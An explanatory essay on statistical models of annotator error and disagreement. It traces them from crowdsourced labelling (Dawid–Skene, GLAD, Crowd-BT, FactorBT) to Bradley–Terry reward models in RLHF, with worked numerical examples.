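# Annotator reliability and disagreement models, from crowdsourcing to reward modeling

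## Preference labels and the models of human error behind them

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually ask annotators, the people who label training data, to read a prompt and two responses and say which response is better. The developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The meaning of the scores depends on what the developers assumed about why annotators disagree, as they often do.

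MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response, at 356 words, lists factors to consider, and the other, at 53 words, leaves the choice to personal preference. Suppose five annotators compare the two, and three choose the long response and two the short one.

The two annotators who disagreed with the other three may have skimmed or pressed the wrong button, in which case they would side with the majority on a second reading. It may also be that nobody erred and the five want different things, since some people like a list of considerations and others find it tiresome. Or they might share the same tastes but have different information, or in effect have been asked different questions. The prompt doesn't say who is asking, so one annotator pictures a shopper with a phone in hand and another pictures someone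 planning a wedding present weeks ahead.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the two dissenting annotators erred, developers can get closer to the right answer by asking more people or by relying on the careful ones. If tastes differ, more careful annotation won't settle the question, because the 3–2 split reflects what those five people prefer, and somebody has to decide whose taste counts. If the annotators pictured different people asking the question, a sentence of context in the prompt might have led all five to agree.

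It is hard to establish how often each explanation holds on real data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. They attributed the disagreement at least partly to length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and to an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which can fairly be read as asking for either of the two responses: one describes itself as a robust database server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits.

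Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotator error. The role of preferences is well supported, but the case against annotator error is weaker than it looks. Their error category covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or forgive, but excludes slips by the annotators themselves, such as careless clicks, which a later reader can't detect from the text. The study does establish that a sensible reason for disagreeing can usually be found.

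A single disagreement can also have several causes at once. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which arises when a task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language annotation, sorts the sources into the data, the task and the annotator, and notes that they interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide annotators by the groups they belong to. The survey also distinguishes random from systematic variation, and a model can learn only the systematic part.

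### From comparisons to a reward

To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that produces one number. They then adjust the network until its numbers predict the comparisons. That step needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Writing r(a) for the score of response a,

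P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If the long necklace response scores 1.2 and the short one 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and the probability that an annotator picks the long one is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. Training does the reverse and estimates the scores from the annotators' choices. The developers compute −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each comparison and adjust the network to lower the sum. If the necklace pair were the only data, with three votes for the long response and two for the short one, the best-fitting gap would be log(3/2), or about 0.405, which makes the predicted probability equal the observed three in five. In a real dataset, the network shares its parameters across all prompts, so other pairs also affect this gap.

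Only the gap matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.8 would fit exactly as well, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, accordingly describe reward differences as the only thing identifiable from comparisons. (A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it.)

The 0.60 could reflect either error or differences in taste, and the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't distinguish them because it uses a single number for both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives one derivation of the formula, in which a person perceives the worth of each option with a random disturbance and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. On this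 account, the two dissenters misperceived and might have voted with the majority on another day. But if three of the five always prefer long answers and two always prefer short ones, the votes and the fitted gap are the same.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) carried this recipe into deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and they did include a small explicit model of error. They had contractors compare video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a reward with the Bradley–Terry formula and likened it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts who wins. Because they expected people to make some mistakes even when the right answer is plain, they also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which turns the probability into 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(gap). Under the plain formula,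 a gap of 5 leaves less than a 1% chance of the wrong answer. With the adjustment, the chance is about 5.6%, and it never falls below 5% however obvious the choice. The 10% was the same for every contractor and every pair of clips.

### Boltzmann rationality

Christiano and colleagues were drawing on an older field, inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour: given the route a driver took, what was the driver after? Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace the idea to a control-theory question of 1964 and its arrival in artificial intelligence to 2000. The early methods assumed that the person acts optimally. That is a brittle assumption, because one wrong turn then counts as proof that the driver wanted to go that way. Several groups soon converged on a softer one, Boltzmann rationality,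 under which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(choose c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every available option c′).

When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices settle on the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the Boltzmann model in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we assume only that a person settles for an outcome that is, on average, within some margin of the best, then the distribution that adds the least extra assumption (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

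Jeon and colleagues also show that many kinds of behaviour fit the formula once the options are specified. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice between the robot halting and carrying on, so it gives evidence about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and shutdowns this way.

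A comparison is the simplest case, with two options. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × r(a)) leaves

P(a beats b) = σ(β × (r(a) − r(b))),

and with β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model. So the standard reward model is a model of human rationality, one in which every person has a rationality coefficient of exactly 1. Ghosal and colleagues note that much earlier work, Christiano and colleagues' included, left β out of the formula and so fixed it at 1 without comment.

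With a single annotator, setting β to 1 only fixes the units of reward, since doubling all the rewards and halving β gives the same probabilities. With several annotators who share a reward, the ratios between their coefficients are meaningful. Given the reward gap of 0.4 between the necklace responses, an annotator with β = 5 picks the long one 88% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 60% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. A negative β describes an annotator who tends to pick the response with the lower reward, perhaps from misreading the scale. At β = −1, the annotator picks the long response only 40% of the time. Three annotators at β = 5 and two at β = 0 would on average give the long response 3.6 votes out of five, so a 3–2 split would be unsurprising, and it would make sense to discount the votes of the two who choose at random. Setting β to 1 for everyone prevents this,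 because it gives all five votes equal weight.

### False beliefs and biased plans

Even with a separate β for each person, Boltzmann rationality allows only random errors. If β is positive, a person chooses the better of two options more than half the time, so enough repeated choices will reveal which one is better. People routinely break this rule. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that infers values by counting choices will predict the smoker's behaviour very well but get the smoker's values wrong.

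Their remedy was to model how preferences lead to actions, including the flaws in that process, and then infer all of it together. They kept a Boltzmann-style noise term and added two kinds of structured error. An agent in their model can hold false beliefs, represented as a probability distribution over states of the world. It can also discount the future hyperbolically, multiplying the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + k × d). With k = 1 and a step of one day, 100 dollars now is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55, so the agent takes the money now. If both payments are 30 days later, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one, but it changes its mind when the day comes. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this reversal, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

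The test bed was a small grid of streets with places to eat. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, but goes into a donut store on the way. Another branch of the store is closer to her starting point, so she would have gone there if she had wanted donuts from the start. Either her behaviour is very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth takes a long detour to the cafe that avoids the donut store. This looks like sophisticated planning, but if a noodle shop along the detour has closed, she may have been heading there because she thought it was open. The same route can fit several accounts of what a person wants, and the inference returns a probability for each.

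In another case, the agent ate at the donut store on two of three trips. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the third trip as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. With a margin of seven points either way, that is barely distinguishable from an even split, and 0.59 is also only weak support for the cafe. People's explanations are stronger evidence. After seeing signs that Alice and Beth both liked the cafe, 120 people rated possible reasons for their routes, and gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation and avoiding it. The experiments show that people reason about other people's errors roughly as the full model does. They don't show whether the inferred preferences are correct,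 because the agents were invented and the standard was human intuition.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from their behavior. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call for models of feedback that differ between people, depend on the setting and change as a person learns or tires. They concede that simple models persist because they keep the learning problem tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make it harder.

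### Five things an explicit model can express

An explicit rationality model is a stated probability model of how a person with given wants, beliefs and weaknesses produces the feedback developers observe. It can represent at least five things relevant to annotators.

1. Reward kept apart from error. The model has one term for what the person wants and another for how the person's choices miss it, so that a choice can count as a mistake.
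2. Error particular to a person. Each annotator k has a rationality coefficient β_k, or some richer description, of their own.
3. Error that varies with the question. Boltzmann rationality already makes close calls more error-prone than easy ones. Beyond that, an annotator may judge recipes well and proofs badly, even when one response is better by the same amount.
4. Systematic error with a direction. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that annotators tend to favour assertive responses over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. If all five annotators lean that way, a sixth will not cancel the lean.
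5. Error caused by false belief or missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues use a prompt that asks for the president of South Africa, with one response naming Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa. An annotator who wants accurate answers and thinks Zuma is still in office will pick the wrong one, for a reason that has nothing to do with carelessness or taste.

The Bradley–Terry model with β fixed at 1 has a limited form of the first of these. It includes a reward and noise, but it treats a lasting difference in taste as noise, just like an accidental click. Evans and colleagues could build far more into their agents because they had data on whole routes through a known map. A comparison between two chatbot responses yields at most one bit per annotator, usually with no record of what the annotator believed or imagined. Which of the five have later annotator models recovered from such data?

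## Estimating each annotator's errors in crowdsourcing, 1979–2020

Statisticians were estimating individual annotators' error rates decades before the first reward models. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of the people who compile a patient's record, even when the patient's true condition is unknown, as it often is. The method works as long as several people answer the same questions about the same patients. The documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics, describes the original use as coding what doctors say about patient histories.

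Their model gives each annotator an error table, or confusion matrix, with a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer the annotator might report. The entry e_k(g, h) is the probability that annotator k reports h when the correct answer is g. Each row sums to 1. The diagonal gives the annotator's accuracy on each answer (*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, 2021). Suppose doctors grade patients as fit for surgery, doubtful or unfit. A cautious doctor might call 30% of the fit patients doubtful but almost never call an unfit one fit, and a single accuracy figure would hide this pattern. *BayesPath* (2026) applies an adapted version to an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides. Without using any correct labels, the method recovered the system's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle and spleen for esophagus.

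### Error rates without an answer key

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely beforehand. Three annotators have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, where the reliability η_k is the probability that annotator k reports the correct answer. The first says A and the other two say B. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is correct and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is correct. The odds for A are therefore 0.144/0.036 = 4, so A has a probability of 0.8 even though the majority chose B. Each annotator's answer multiplies the odds of the answer chosen by η_k/(1 − η_k), which is 9 for the first annotator and 1.5 for each of the others. It would take six annotators with a reliability of 0.6 to outweigh the first.

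That calculation takes the reliabilities as known. Without an answer key, the evidence about them comes from how often the annotators agree. If annotators j and k err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability η_j η_k + (1 − η_j)(1 − η_k). So the careful annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The formula rearranges to

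2 × agreement − 1 = (2η_j − 1)(2η_k − 1),

which gives 0.16 for each pair that includes the careful annotator and 0.04 for the remaining pair. Multiply 0.16 by 0.16, divide by 0.04, and what remains is (2η_1 − 1)² = 0.64, so η_1 = 0.9. The square root could also be negative, in which case the three reliabilities would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the agreement rates would be exactly the same.

With only two annotators, the rate at which they agree isn't enough to determine how reliable each one is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's model to combine the outputs of two language-model classifiers, so it also needs outside information, which it gets from 400 human labels and a prior that favours accurate annotators.

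Real data also have gaps, more than two answers and lopsided error tables. Dawid and Skene therefore used expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing the hidden quantities, here the correct answers, and refitting the parameters to those guesses:

1. Begin with the votes. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) starts from the majority answer, and other versions start from the share of votes for each answer.
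2. Re-estimate the error tables, counting each guess in proportion to its probability. If A has a probability of 0.8 on some item, an annotator who said A gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and one who said B gets 0.2. Re-estimate how common each answer is in the same way.
3. Recompute the probability of each possible answer g to each item. It is proportional to the overall frequency of g multiplied by e_k(g, h) for every annotator k, where h is the answer that k gave.
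4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For the three annotators, with a very large number of items and vote shares as the starting point, the first pass gives estimated accuracies of 0.72 for the careful annotator and 0.70 for the others, because the careful one agrees with the group slightly more often. The careful annotator's answers then get slightly more weight, which changes the guesses about the correct answers and widens the gap. After six passes the estimates are about 0.74 and 0.65, and they eventually settle at 0.9 and 0.6. Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure", though in general it is only guaranteed to find a local optimum.

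The method depends heavily on its assumptions. *Fast Dawid-Skene* assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is doubtful for questions of taste. *Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025), which uses clustering algorithms as the annotators, also assumes that all annotators receive the same information and that their errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Suppose a shared habit makes the two weaker annotators agree on every item, while each is still right 60% of the time. The equations above then give them each a reliability of 1 and the careful annotator 0.58. A shared preference for assertive responses would have the same effect, since the model would treat the resulting agreement as evidence of skill.

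In footnotes to *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) concede that radiologists break these assumptions. Almost all radiologists label an advanced cancer the same way because it is easy to see, so their answers are correlated. Some are also better at finding particular kinds of lesion because of their training, so one error table can't describe a radiologist's errors on every scan. *BayesPath* has a related problem because its votes on a slide all come from the same system applied to different views. It reduces the weight of each vote so that all the views of a slide together count as one label.

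### Difficult items and trained classifiers

Dawid and Skene's error tables allow for differences between annotators but not between items with the same correct answer. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), added a number for each item. In their model, GLAD,

P(annotator k labels item i correctly) = σ(α_k × c_i),

where α_k is the annotator's expertise and c_i, which is always positive, measures how clear the item is. An annotator with expertise 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of clarity 1 and 55% of the time on an item of clarity 0.1. When α_k is 0, the annotator guesses. A negative α_k describes someone who can tell the answers apart but reports the wrong one, whether from malice or because they misread the instructions, and the fitted model turns such an annotator's labels around.

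A simulation in the same paper shows why clarity matters. Fifty annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy enough that nobody made a mistake. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority vote got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (Whitehill and colleagues give the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but it must have been the reverse. With 48 good annotators out of 50, the majority would hardly ever be wrong, whereas 48 bad ones and two good ones would produce roughly the error rate they report.)

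Dawid and Skene's method does badly here because the easy images make bad annotators look more accurate than they are on the hard ones. Over all the images, a bad annotator is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%, so one good annotator's vote counts as much as three bad annotators' votes. On the hard images, where the votes differ, it should count as much as about 18.

Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD on real labels. They asked 20 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, whether the smiles in 160 photographs were Duchenne smiles, the kind that involves the muscle around the eyes. They then compared the results with the labels of two certified experts. GLAD matched the experts on 125 images (78.12%) and majority vote on 115 (71.88%), a modest gain on a small set. Because the test compared GLAD only with majority vote, it is impossible to tell how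 much of the gain came from modelling difficulty and how much from modelling annotators. When the researchers added labels that tended to be the opposite of the truth, majority vote's accuracy fell steeply and GLAD's hardly changed.

GLAD gives each question one clarity number for all annotators, so it can represent a question that is hard for everyone but not one that is hard only for people who know no chemistry.

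Raykar and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted to train a classifier that would find cancer in medical images, and the only sure way to label the training images was a biopsy, which is expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous. They had several radiologists' opinions instead. Their model gives each radiologist two reliabilities: sensitivity, the probability of reporting cancer when it is there, and specificity, the probability of reporting none when it is absent. They then fitted these numbers and the classifier together, by EM. The odds that image i shows cancer are

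(p_i / (1 − p_i)) × (a_i / b_i),

where p_i is the classifier's current probability of cancer, a_i is the probability of the radiologists' answers if cancer is present, and b_i is their probability if it is absent. Each round retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities and then uses its new predictions to update them.

The classifier in effect acts as another annotator. Suppose A means cancer in the three-annotator example, where the votes alone gave odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. If the classifier puts the probability of cancer at only 0.1 because the image resembles many benign ones, the combined odds drop to 4/9, a probability of about 0.31. The classifier also applies what it has learned from other images, which helps when few people have labelled each one. The design works with any classifier that can learn from probabilistic labels, including the neural networks that came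 later.

Raykar and colleagues also derived the weight of each radiologist's vote. In log-odds, the weight is log(sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) + log(specificity / (1 − specificity)). A radiologist with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3 gets a weight of zero, because reporting cancer in 70% of images with cancer and 70% of images without it provides no information.

### From labels to comparisons

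A comparison has two possible answers, so in principle the same methods apply to each pair separately, but in practice there are far too many pairs. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank 491 documents by reading difficulty. They had 12,728 comparisons for 120,295 possible pairs, so most pairs had no votes. They therefore needed a score for each document, as in the Bradley–Terry model, to use comparisons of some pairs to estimate the others.

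Their model, Crowd-BT, supposes that each comparison has a correct outcome, which is a over b with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). Annotator k reports that outcome with probability η_k and its reverse otherwise. The annotator can thus end up choosing a in two ways, by reporting a correct a or by reversing a correct b, and adding the two gives

P(k prefers a to b) = η_k σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (1 − η_k) σ(r(b) − r(a)).

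This flip model reduces to Bradley–Terry at η_k = 1. At η_k = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 whatever the scores are, so that annotator's choices don't affect the fitted scores. At η_k = 0, the annotator's choices count in reverse. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time gives the same formula with η fixed at 0.95 for everyone.

Crowd-BT has two sources of randomness, one in the correct outcome and one in the annotator. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) gives a natural reading of the first. The correct outcome varies because a document that most people prefer may still be the worse one for a minority who are neither careless nor malicious. On this reading, the model separates differences in taste from error. But it draws taste independently for each comparison, so it cannot represent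 a person whose taste differs from the majority's on every question, and it gives that person a low η_k instead.

Another way to give annotators different error rates is to change how clearly they perceive the options. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, go back to the idea that a person perceives each option's worth with a random disturbance and picks whichever looks better. They divide annotator k's disturbances by a coefficient β_k, so that an accurate annotator has small ones. The annotator perceives r(a) + ε_a/β_k and r(b) + ε_b/β_k, and for a positive β_k prefers a when ε_b − ε_a is less than β_k(r(a) − r(b)). If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of that is

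P(k prefers a to b) = σ(β_k (r(a) − r(b))).

This scaled model is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with a separate rationality coefficient for each person. It also resembles GLAD, with the gap between the rewards in place of an item's clarity. Jin and colleagues allow β_k to be negative, to cover an annotator who ranks everything in reverse order. An earlier model, which Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, gave each annotator a separate variance but could not be used to distinguish an annotator who ranks at random from one who ranks in reverse. Jin and colleagues also point out that noisy perception, unlike Crowd-BT, extends naturally to rankings of three or more items.

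The two models can look alike on close calls and differ on obvious ones. Here is the probability of choosing the better option for an annotator with η = 0.9 under the flip model and one with β = 0.5 under the scaled model:

| Reward gap | Flip model, η = 0.9 | Scaled model, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The flip model caps accuracy at 0.90 however obvious the choice, while the scaled model's accuracy approaches 1 as the choice gets easier. Which is more realistic depends on why people err. The flip model describes accidental clicks well, because people click the wrong button on obvious pairs too. Someone who reads carefully but judges quality poorly will still notice a very large difference, as in the scaled model.

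The choice of model also affects how much one wrong answer can distort the fit. If an annotator picks the worse option when the two scores differ by 20, the flip model gives that answer a probability of 0.10, for a training loss of −log(0.10), or 2.3. The scaled model gives it a probability of about 0.00005, for a loss of 10. Reducing that loss requires lowering the annotator's coefficient or moving the two scores closer together, even if the annotator got everything else right.

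Both sets of researchers tested their models on the reading data, where 624 annotators had each made at most 40 comparisons. Chen and colleagues measured how often the fitted scores put two documents in the right order. At the best setting for each method, Crowd-BT scored 69.8%, the variance model 68.6% and plain Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley–Terry gave the lowest score, 67.0%. The gains are small partly because the annotators were already good, and Crowd-BT estimated about half of them to be perfect.

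Jin and colleagues scored the models with Kendall's tau, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. On the reading data, Bradley–Terry scored 0.347, Crowd-BT 0.374 and their own scaled model 0.376. They also asked 199 people to compare the populations of 15 countries, and the three models scored 0.752, 0.771 and 0.791. The 15 countries form only 105 pairs, of which Bradley–Terry ordered 92 correctly, Crowd-BT 93 and the scaled model 94.

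Their simulations are more informative about the form of the error model, since they generated the data from the scaled model. In one setting, three annotators had a coefficient of 10 and six had a coefficient of 0.25, so most of the answers were close to random. Kendall's tau was 0.879 for Bradley–Terry, 0.962 for Crowd-BT and 0.964 for the scaled model. Modelling the annotators made a clear difference, but Crowd-BT's flip model did almost as well as the scaled model, even on data that favoured the scaled one.

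Reliability estimates can also guide data collection. Chen and colleagues' system chose both the next pair and the annotator to ask. It tested annotators on pairs it was already confident about and sent uncertain pairs to the reliable ones. They report that it reached 90% of the best accuracy on the reading data for 3% of the labelling cost. The testing is essential, because in a simulation without it, accuracy rose quickly and then declined as a result of the system sending many pairs to bad annotators.

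### Errors that lean one way

Neither the flip model nor the scaled model can represent an annotator's preference for whatever is on the left of the screen. Market researchers had documented this position bias by 1969. Crowd-BT can account for an annotator who always clicks on the left only by setting η_k near 0.5 and ignoring all of that annotator's comparisons. This loses no useful information if the annotator never reads the options. But many people choose by habit only when they are tired or unsure, and ignoring them also discards the comparisons they made properly.

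Bugakova and colleagues, at the search company Yandex, built a model called FactorBT to separate the two kinds of answer. With probability w_k, annotator k judges the options by the Bradley–Terry formula, and otherwise reacts to features that should have no bearing on the result:

P(k prefers a to b) = w_k σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (1 − w_k) σ(x · v_k).

Here x lists the irrelevant features of the task, and v_k measures how strongly each one pulls on annotator k. If screen position is the only feature, x is 1 when a is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. For the necklace responses from the opening example, with a reward gap of 0.4, an annotator might judge properly 70% of the time and have a pull of 3 towards the left. This annotator would pick the long response 70% of the time when it is on the left and 43% of the time when it is on the right. Because the model includes the positions, it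 can attribute that difference to the pull and still learn from the annotator's proper judgments.

The researchers tested FactorBT on the reading data by adding simulated annotators who always chose the first passage, up to the number of real annotators. FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable while the other methods' accuracy fell. FactorBT was also the most accurate method without simulated annotators, which suggests that the real ones had some position bias.

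They then ran a test with a known right answer. Annotators on Yandex's crowdsourcing platform compared Google's first page of search results, which should be better, with Yandex's fifth page for the same query. These annotators tended to favour Yandex, which some could recognise from the fonts and background even with the name hidden. As the researchers added annotators who always chose the page on the left, only FactorBT and plain Bradley–Terry ranked Google ahead throughout.

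A second test gave less clear results. It compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a spoiled version of the query, such as "Tom" in place of "Tom and Jerry", so that Yandex should win. Half of the added annotators always chose the option on the left and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both found the right winner, but Crowd-BT looked steadier, although it doesn't model bias. Bugakova and colleagues leave this for further study. One possible reason is that always choosing Yandex happened to give the right answer here, so Crowd-BT may have benefited from giving weight to the annotators who did so.

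It is also harder to estimate each person's pull than the scores. In a simulation with about 40 comparisons per annotator, the estimated scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, but the estimated pulls had correlations of only 0.50 and 0.47. (The paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51 for this simulation, which is near chance and hard to square with the 0.92.)

FactorBT is an early model of systematic error with a direction, the fourth item on the list of what an explicit rationality model can express. But the modeller has to name the irrelevant features in advance. Screen position is an easy case, since it has nothing to do with quality and developers can shuffle it. Length is harder, because it can't be shuffled and some people want long responses. The modeller must decide before fitting whether to treat a pull towards length as a bias or a taste. Later work has looked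 at biases shared by groups of annotators. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) develops methods for these and argues that annotators' biases in crowdsourced comparisons have still not had enough attention.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

In the scaled model, the data depend on the rewards and coefficients only through the product β_k (r(a) − r(b)). Changing the rewards and coefficients in a way that keeps every such product the same therefore doesn't change the fit, however many comparisons there are.

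Adding a constant to all the rewards is one such change, as in the plain Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues and Jin and colleagues fix the constant by convention, for example by requiring the scores to sum to zero. In a reward model the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. These differences don't matter when the only aim is to choose among responses to one prompt.

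The scale of the rewards is also free, as in Boltzmann rationality generally, so the data determine only the ratios between the coefficients. In the flip model the scale isn't free, because rescaling the rewards would change how quickly an annotator's accuracy approaches the cap.

The sign causes much more trouble, because reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient leaves their products unchanged. With a reward gap of 0.4, three annotators with coefficients of 5, 1 and −1 choose a with probabilities 0.88, 0.60 and 0.40. A gap of −0.4 and coefficients of −5, −1 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities, but now b is better and two annotators tend to prefer the worse option, instead of one. Jin and colleagues mention the problem, but they write as if reversing either the scores or the coefficients would leave the fit unchanged, when it takes both. In the flip model, the equivalent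 change is to reverse the rewards and replace each η_k with 1 − η_k. The same ambiguity gave the three annotators at the start a second solution of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

The comparisons alone don't determine the sign, so most methods set it by assuming that annotators are usually right. They build this assumption into the starting values or a prior. Chen and colleagues start every η_k at 1, and Jin and colleagues start every β_k at 1. *SkillAggregation* (2024), which combines the judgments of language models, starts a two-answer version of Dawid and Skene's method from random reliabilities between 0.5 and 1. Whitehill and colleagues use a prior centred on positive expertise.

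Chen and colleagues simulated a case where the assumption is wrong. They drew the reliabilities of 100 annotators from a distribution with an average of 0.333, so most were wrong more often than right. Starting from η_k = 1, Crowd-BT ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly. Chance would give 50%, so the model had learned the ranking quite well, but in reverse. When they instead estimated each annotator's starting reliability from their accuracy on five gold questions (questions with known answers), Crowd-BT ordered 89.7% of pairs correctly.

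When data are scarce, a reliable majority of annotators may not be enough to get the ranking right. In one of Jin and colleagues' simulations, a third of the annotators were reversed, and each annotator's answer to any given question had a 20% chance of entering the data. Across 100 trials, the scaled model's Kendall's tau averaged 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.380, compared with 0.805 and 0.051 when none of the same annotators were reversed. Jin and colleagues don't comment on the wider spread, but if the ranking had come out upside down in about six of the 100 trials, the mean and standard deviation would be very close to those reported for the reversed case.

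A single gold question could in principle settle the sign for every annotator, because the comparisons already show which annotators tend to agree with each other. However, a few gold questions per annotator give the fit a better starting point in practice. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers without experts could make gold questions from pairs on which more than ten annotators voted and at least 90% agreed. This may help with tuning, but it again assumes that the majority is right, so it can't correct the majority's errors.

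Gold questions work for reading levels and populations because somebody can look up the answer. There is no answer to look up for whether the long or the short necklace response is better, so the majority's preferences must determine the sign of each annotator's coefficient. If most annotators prefer long responses and one consistently prefers short ones, the scaled model gives that person a negative coefficient and counts each of their votes for a short response as evidence that the long one is better.

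## How language-model training came to pool its annotators, 2017–2022

When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons, they stored each comparison as two video clips and the annotator's preference. They split the preference evenly between the clips for a tie and discarded the pair if the annotator couldn't compare them. They didn't store who had answered, so the reward model couldn't treat one person's answers differently from another's. The researchers don't report how many annotators took part, how they screened annotators or how often two annotators agreed.

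The omission mattered less for these tasks than it would for chatbot responses. Annotators comparing clips of a one-legged robot were told to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. Most pairs therefore had a right answer, and the researchers could check the trained agents against the true score. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, those of a simulated annotator that never erred. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between annotators as one possible reason for the shortfall, along with mistakes and an uneven pace of labelling, but they didn't measure any of these separately.

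### One error rate for everyone

The one explicit error term, a 10% chance of a random answer, reduces the effect of a surprising answer on the scores. In training, each comparison raises the chosen clip's score and lowers the other's by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss. Suppose the current scores favour one clip by 5 and an annotator picks the other. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula the slope is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. With the 10% term it is 0.11, so the answer has about a ninth of the effect. When the two scores are equal, the slopes are nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.45.

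So the term discounts an answer because it is surprising, whoever gave it. Suppose one annotator answers at random half the time and another never does. Most of the careless annotator's random answers will be on pairs with modest gaps, where they count almost in full. If the model instead fitted a reliability η_k for each person, the surprising answers would lower the careless annotator's estimated reliability, and all of that annotator's answers would then count for less, including those on close pairs.

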